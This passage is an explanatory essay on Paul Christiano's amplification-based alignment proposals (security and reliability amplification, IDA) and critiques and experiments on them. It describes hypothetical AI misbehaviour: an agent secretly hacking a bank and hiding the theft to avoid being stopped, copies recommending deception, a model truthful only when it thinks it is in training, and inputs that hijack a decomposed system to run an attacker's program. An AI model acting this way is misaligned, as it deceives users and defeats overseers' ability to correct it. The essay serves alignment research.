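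### Safe pieces that run an attacker's program

In 2018, Christiano announced a contest, *Prize for probable problems*, offering $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. He gave $3,000 of it to a commenter, Eric Langlois, for an objection to the idea that a system made of safe parts is itself safe.

Langlois pointed out that meta-execution is *Turing complete*, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can. One pointer can hold the contents of a computer's memory and another the position at which the machine is reading, while the workers perform the steps. A group organised this way does not have to run every program it is given. But systems often turn out to be Turing complete when nobody intended it, and Langlois expected the same of any group that is useful for general questions. Some input would then make the group run a program of the attacker's choice, which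 could produce any output even though each worker saw only a harmless step.

Christiano compared such attacks to return-oriented programming, a computer security technique in which the attacker cannot add code to a program but can influence the order in which existing fragments run. This is often enough to make the fragments perform an arbitrary computation, even though each one is legitimate code that does what its author intended.

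William Saunders, another participant, added that people might have to accept Turing completeness and hope that the malicious inputs are hard to find. In that case, splitting the input into small pieces could make the group as a whole less secure, even though it makes each member more secure. Somebody who sees the whole input may notice that it is a disguised program, but a worker who sees only two symbols and a pointer cannot.

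One possible reply is that the ability to run any program is not a flaw in itself. An ordinary computer has that ability too, but it can store a hostile program as a text file without running it. Security as Christiano defines it depends on how hard it is to find an input that the workers will treat as instructions. But his quantitative argument does not measure that difficulty, because it deals with the complexity of individual questions and not with the combined effect of a long series of them. The workers can also introduce bugs of their own, since dividing up a task resembles programming, and removing the weak points of a single human does not prevent those bugs.

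Christiano described Langlois's objection as an intuition pump for why security amplification is likely to be harder than it seems. In the discussion of the contest, he said he had to lower his goals for security amplification because of an earlier comment, though he believed the scheme survived in a slightly different form. He later added a note to the October 2016 essay, saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him but, without giving a reason, that meta-execution "on its own can't work".

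### Knowledge that does not survive division

Restricting workers to small pieces also limits what the group can do when nobody is attacking. In Dai's example, a skilled translator has learned from many sentences but cannot explain most of that knowledge, because it becomes available only when the translator reads a sentence in context. If no worker may see the whole sentence, the group cannot use that knowledge.

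Christiano accepted the loss and proposed dividing up tasks anyway. Translations would get worse, and after enough rounds the system might know no French and just recommend a dictionary. In effect, the human overseer would be replaced by an "impoverished overseer" who can answer only the billion most common questions. The rarest of these have a complexity of at least 30 bits, slightly more than the 27 bits he felt fairly safe about.

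The approach then depends on whether this overseer is *universal*, meaning that enough copies of it, suitably organised, could become arbitrarily intelligent. The copies would not need to know French, for example, if they could work out how to learn it from books and people. If the overseer is universal, a table of human answers to simple questions would be a complete "core" for reasoning, which researchers could study directly. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about an even chance that it would use a core people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

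He also sketched how a group might translate without a translator. The group would turn the source text into a representation of its meaning, then turn that representation into the target language. To find the meaning of a phrase, workers would split it in two, list the plausible meanings of each half, combine them and judge how likely each combination is, using a large database of sentences. Dai asked him to apply this to an ambiguous sentence saying that some of the undisciplined children in a class couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds. It can mean that only some of the undisciplined children were restless, or that the undisciplined children were restless in general. Christiano's procedure readily found one reading, but he was not sure it could find the other without a very large search.

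Learning from mistakes is difficult too. When a customer sends back a bad translation, somebody has to find the faulty step among an enormous number of steps. A human programmer would check whether the intermediate results make sense, but that takes the feeling for language that the group has given up. Saunders suggested starting from the corrected answer and asking, for each step in turn, how its inputs should have been different. This could work when an answer clearly depends on one input, but it is harder when a wrong choice between two meanings came from thousands of small judgments.

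Dai's most important point was that helpfulness may be like translation. Christiano wants agents to be *corrigible*, meaning honest and cooperative towards the user and careful to leave the user able to correct them. Dai argued that people do this by relying on much that they know, but can't put into words, about what others mean and want. An overseer who works in small pieces would take requests too literally, often without noticing that they were ambiguous. It could try to learn better from other people, but large pieces of conversation might corrupt those people, and small ones leave out what the overseer needs to learn. Dai concluded that nobody had shown a safe way to learn corrigibility. Christiano awarded this argument and the surrounding discussion $5,000, half the prize money.

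In his reply, Christiano distinguished incompetence from incorrigibility. If a user asks an AI to make some money, and it secretly hacks into a bank because it does not realise that the user would object, he considered the AI incompetent. It would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew that the user would otherwise stop it. He expected a competent agent to avoid the theft easily, and wanted a core of reasoning that never works against correction and becomes more competent as people amplify it. To decide whether a failure was part of the problem he was trying to solve, he asked whether a secure human assistant might make the same mistake.

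Dai acknowledged that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility, and Christiano called the criticism reasonable but not decisive. The distinction answers the claim that dividing work into small pieces makes an agent work against its user, but it does not make the bank any safer. An agent that understands people much less well than a human assistant will either have to refuse many requests or make more of these mistakes, at least until amplification restores the understanding lost by dividing the work.

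A competitor who trains a system on whole sentences does not face this delay. In the contest discussion, a commenter concluded that Christiano's scheme could be aligned if it divided tasks finely enough, or match the best systems if it did not, but could not do both. Christiano answered that he was trying to match particular techniques, mainly reinforcement learning, and that copying human expertise raises separate problems. This narrower goal is more achievable, but developers who want the best translator still have a reason to choose the system trained on whole sentences.

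## What happens when amplification is repeated, from ALBA to IDA

Both October essays analyse a single round of amplification. A training scheme has to repeat it many times, so any ability, reliability or good intent lost in one round is missing from the next. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is the later and more general form of ALBA's loop. It still alternates between a slow overseer and a fast learner, and the overseer must still stay ahead of the learner. But the human takes part in every round instead of only the first, and the learner may copy the overseer's answers instead of seeking its approval.

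*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the simplest version. Let M be a model and Amp(M) the procedure in which a human answers a question with M's help. Training makes M imitate Amp(M). This gives the human a better assistant, which improves Amp(M), and M is then trained to imitate the improved procedure. If M starts out useless and imitates perfectly, after one round it is as good as a person working alone, after two as good as a person with assistants of that standard, and after ten as good as a tree of people ten levels deep. M gives its answer in one step, without running the tree. Real imitation is imperfect, so if amplification adds an amount *a* to M's ability and training loses an amount *d*, a round makes progress only when *a* is larger than *d*.

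### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano found a working example of such a loop in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without any record of human games. His 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes two functions that the program learns. The function p predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and v predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search, using p and v to decide which possible continuations to explore. The search usually finds a better move than p would alone. Training then adjusts p to predict the result of the search directly, and a better p makes the next search stronger.

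In Christiano's terms, p is the fast policy, the search amplifies it, and the training distils the result. He called the program a proof of concept for an alignment strategy because it improves by approaching a fixed point of a search procedure, not by maximising a hand-written reward. He did not suggest using the same search outside Go, because searching for the best way to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He thought that letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might.

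The comparison with AlphaGo Zero fails where there is no final result to learn from. Every simulated game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play at random, and the result corrects v and, through the search, p. A system that answers questions about economic policy gets no such result, so if the human and the model agree on a wrong answer, the next model learns it. One participant in the discussion of the post accepted that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said that this had partly motivated later experiments.

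In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky used Go to make the same point. He described a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 steps, runs it for another 200 and repeats the process. If the original network's play stops improving after some number of steps, this only reaches that limit sooner, and nothing in the process reveals whether the moves are good. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time, but he did not consider this a strong objection. He expected that people, even those with little time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

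### Compounding errors

Repetition also multiplies accidents. Suppose an amplified policy makes ten calls, each call fails independently 1 per cent of the time, and one failure ruins the answer. The policy then fails with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent.

If the next model copies this policy, including its failures, and another round of amplification calls that model ten times, the failure rate rises to about 63 per cent.

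Christiano's remedy, which he published between the two essays, was *reliability amplification*. He modelled an unreliable policy as a lottery that yields an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε. The procedure draws three agents, lets them talk, and asks each to propose an action. The agents then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the procedure picks at random among those with the most votes. In the best case, two aligned agents always outvote a hostile one, so the group fails only if at least two of the three are hostile:

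3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³.

For ε = 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent. The chance that at least one of ten calls to such groups fails is about 0.3 per cent, so the policy is more reliable than before.

The result depends heavily on the vote. If the group chose at random among the three proposals whenever one agent was hostile, the failure rate would stay at about ε. If the hostile agent wins one such vote in ten, the group fails about 0.32 per cent of the time, and ten calls bring the rate back above 3 per cent. The aligned agents therefore have to be quite good at recognising each other's proposals, or the procedure has to repeat the voting.

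Ordinary computers avoid much of this difficulty because a calculation has one right answer and all working copies agree on it. Christiano's agents may be choosing among 99 good answers and one bad one. If they pick at random and cannot agree on which answers are good, no vote will reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. A long project is harder still, because each of the three agents may have a different plan. Once the group adopts one agent's first step, the other two cannot take over unless all three have built a shared plan that any of them could continue.

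The agents must also be about equally capable. A hostile agent much cleverer than the others could persuade them, or steer the choice between their two proposals towards the one with a flaw they cannot see. Their failures must be independent too. Voting does harm against an attack that works on every copy, because if each agent fails 90 per cent of the time, the majority fails 97 per cent.

Finally, agents who spend time checking each other have less time to think, so reliability amplification costs some ability. Let one round of it divide the failure rate by R and reduce ability by Δ, and let one round of capability amplification multiply the failure rate by R′ and increase ability by Δ′. Christiano hoped for procedures with

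Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

In words, the ability gained for each unit of reliability given up must exceed the ability lost in restoring that unit. The condition uses logarithms because failure rates multiply. For example, suppose a capability round adds 5 points of ability and makes failures ten times as common, while a reliability round removes 3 points and makes failures a hundred times rarer. Two capability rounds and one reliability round add 7 points and leave the failure rate where it started. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that such procedures exist. They would also have to be efficient enough to use in training.

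### Can aligned agents form an unaligned group?

Voting protects the group from a few bad members, but Yudkowsky's objection applies even when every member means well. He argued that an agent's good intentions can guide only what it understands, and none of the operators understands the program they are running. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the man can't use it to order the dish he would like. Letting the operators depart from the rules wouldn't help, because they can't tell whether the program is doing good or harm.

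Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment results from particular optimization pressures, meaning processes that search hard for something other than what people want. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that increases ability without introducing one, and repeat.

Christiano gives an example of how easily a group of copies can introduce a problem. An agent deciding what to do asks one copy what the user wants, then asks another which action is best by those values. Both questions are innocent, but the first answer will leave something out, and the second copy searches for the action that scores highest on that incomplete description. If deceiving the user scores well, the second copy, answering literally, will recommend deception, even though neither copy meant the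 user any harm. One precaution is to require every branch of the tree to be corrigible by itself, so that the second copy would also have to ask whether the user would object.

Christiano conceded to Yudkowsky the general point that "even if the agents are aligned, they can implement unaligned optimization", and said that if they do, "we're back to square one". When another critic accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure, he said removing it was the goal and listed several sources he was struggling with. People may have to optimise deliberately to stay competitive, ideas may spread through the group because they are good at spreading, and some inputs may make a member pursue harmful plans.

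Christiano had a partial defence for the case where the group adopts a predictive theory that works but that nobody understands. Such a theory might contain an agent with its own goals. But to subvert the group, that agent has to think about how to do it, and people might be able to break those thoughts down and inspect them even if they could not have invented the theory. This answers Yudkowsky's objection only if inspection is easier to divide into smaller tasks than invention.

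### What distillation adds

Even a perfectly aligned group only provides the training data, and the model that learns from it can have flaws that no member of the group has. Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube while also using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A test can easily confirm that the program solves the cube, but confirming that it does nothing else is much harder. An exact imitation of a good person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties. But exact imitation is extremely hard, even for an imitator far smarter than its target. A person, for example, cannot imitate a pocket calculator without pencil and paper.

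Christiano agreed and did not rely on exact imitation. He wanted a smarter overseer with access to the learner's internal workings, the informed oversight that ALBA already needed. He also wanted separate methods for situations the training data did not cover, and considered adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the model misbehave), verification and transparency. He had earlier suggested comparing many predictors and discarding any that proved unfaithful. Yudkowsky objected that a million predictors would make the system a million times slower. Christiano said that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom the approach, and he had become pessimistic about versions that needed less computation. He wrote that if somebody convinced him that either informed oversight or reliable training was impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

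*An overview of 11 proposals* adds oversight of M by Amp(M) whenever the training target changes, so that the human and the current model can examine what they are about to rely on. Researchers disagree about how far such methods can go. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano was optimistic about verification, interpretability and adversarial training, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was pessimistic. A commenter on the AlphaGo Zero post considered safe distillation the hardest part of the scheme and tried to estimate how much time it would add. If a company needed X years to build a generally intelligent agent by any means, the commenter gave it a 5 per cent chance of building an aligned one with IDA within 2X years and a 30 per cent chance within 10X. The estimate assumed that distillation uses only supervised learning, and the commenter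 offered little evidence for the figures beyond the expectation that unrestricted training will outperform training that people must be able to trust.

### Experiments on parts of the loop

The first substantial test ran the complete loop on small problems. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained networks on five computational tasks. In one, the network receives a permutation, a rule that rearranges up to 64 items, and must predict where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. A question about six applications splits into two smaller ones: where the item is after three, and where an item in that position goes after three more. A short hand-written program did the splitting in place of a human. A second network learned to imitate this program and worked out answers by querying copies of the main network. The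 main network then learned to produce those answers directly.

The method learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The loop can therefore be stable without anybody supplying answers to the hard questions. However, the program did receive the correct answer whenever it asked an elementary question, such as where a single application sends an item. These answers provided some of the outside feedback that the result of a game provides in Go. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment could not show whether people can divide up realistic tasks.

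Ought (2020) tested human judgment without training any model. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations as rebuttals. Each judge then saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed. The test covered 49 arguments with two levels of support and collected 1,552 judgments. The group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones.

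That is better than guessing, but Ought chose the cut-off for each step after seeing the results. With more ordinary-looking cut-offs, accuracy fell from 69 to 59 per cent, and only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and some steps misled them in the same direction. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", and the evidence that they were older was scattered through the review, so no short rebuttal could capture it. Adding judges does not correct this kind of error. In the trial, judges only had to check a decomposition made by someone who had read the whole text, which is easier than finding one.

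Language models have since made much larger trials possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used gpt-4.1-mini, a small and inexpensive model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. They used 20 discs, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model received the current position, the previous move and a strategy, and returned one move and the new position. For each move, the system called the model repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, and it completed the puzzle without an error.

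If a single call is right with probability p and there is one competing wrong answer, a required lead of k votes selects the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

Suppose p is 99.9 per cent. Without voting, a million moves would contain about a thousand errors. With a lead of three, each move has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, so the chance of any error in the solution is around 0.1 per cent. Redundancy works very well here, but the conditions are much easier than those Christiano's agents face, because every move has one correct answer and votes can be compared by exact match.

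Even here, the errors were not fully independent. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than chance predicts, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. They also supplied the strategy themselves, so the experiment tests only whether models can reliably carry out a decomposition that people have found. In preliminary work on multiplying large numbers, they let models propose and vote on the decomposition too, with promising results.

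*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) is mainly about choosing how to divide a task. Its system resembles the shared-memory version of capability amplification. It stores a long text outside the model, and the model writes programs that inspect pieces of the text and call further models on them. On one test, which requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself. With the external memory but no further calls, it scored 43.9. One level of calls raised the score to 58.0, and three levels raised it to 76.0. More than half of the improvement therefore came from letting the model write programs, but deeper recursion also helped considerably.

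Qwen3-Coder, which makes more programming mistakes, did not benefit in the same way. On a related test, its score rose from 43.5 to 48.0 with one level of calls but fell to 32.0 with three, because models at lower levels repeated the mistakes. Deeper recursion did help it on one search task. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the main experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports redundant calls, very long running times and answers that lost their required format. More capable models may avoid many of these failures, but a tree of calls that helps one model can make another perform worse.

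Another result bears on the dispute about decomposition. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 per cent of a set of long reasoning problems alone, 50.6 per cent with one level of calls, and 65.6 per cent when Zhang and colleagues also gave it hints on how to divide the problems. In mathematics, the model solved 26.0 per cent alone, while the recursive system solved 5.6 per cent without hints and 32.0 per cent with them. The model could answer many of the subproblems but often failed to identify them without hints.

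Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model on 1,000 examples of a larger one working recursively, which improved the small model's results by a median of 28 per cent. This taught the small model to delegate better, but IDA also requires distillation, in which a model learns to give the whole tree's answer without delegating and then serves as the assistant in a stronger tree. Because the training happened only once, it does not show whether gains continue or errors accumulate over many rounds.

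### Christiano's later assessment

Christiano's method was to propose a training strategy, look for any plausible case in which it would lead to catastrophe, and then change the strategy. He counted a story of failure as plausible until somebody showed otherwise. This method, rather than a failed experiment, led him away from IDA. In a reply under *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, written in 2021 or later, he still considered IDA a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but described it as a research direction that nobody had fully worked out.

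By then he saw two limits on what it could do. A model may have learned things that no question-and-answer process brings out, because people cannot check what it reports. The tree of reasoning behind an answer can also be arbitrarily large compared with what the overseer could handle, but its size now seemed to depend on the models' capability. Christiano had discussed some of these issues before 2018, without knowing whether they required small adjustments or a different algorithm.

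They led him to *imitative generalization*, in which people use machine learning to search for background knowledge that they find credible and that helps them predict well. He regarded it as continuous with IDA, with similar assumptions and much the same upper limit, HCH. It did not handle every case either, and he turned to the hardest ones. *Recursive reward modelling* lets overseers judge actions after seeing the consequences, so a learner can use abilities its overseers do not understand. But it requires a group of weaker agents to keep a stronger one under control, and he was unwilling to rely on it.

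Christiano's current work concentrates on the learned model itself. *Returning to ARC* (2026) announced his return as executive director of the Alignment Research Center, which seeks mechanistic explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. He notes that researchers can measure how often a recent model solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but cannot predict the rate by analysing how the model works. If they could explain a model's behaviour this way, they could foresee, for example, that it would tell the truth only when it believed it was in training, and change the training to correct this. Distillation can introduce this kind of flaw, and better amplification would not remove it.

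Christiano estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and about a 10 per cent chance that the organisation achieves its most ambitious goals in time. The plan assumes that good explanations of networks exist, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding them is not much harder than training the networks, which he thinks is less likely than not. If the second assumption is wrong, he sees a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
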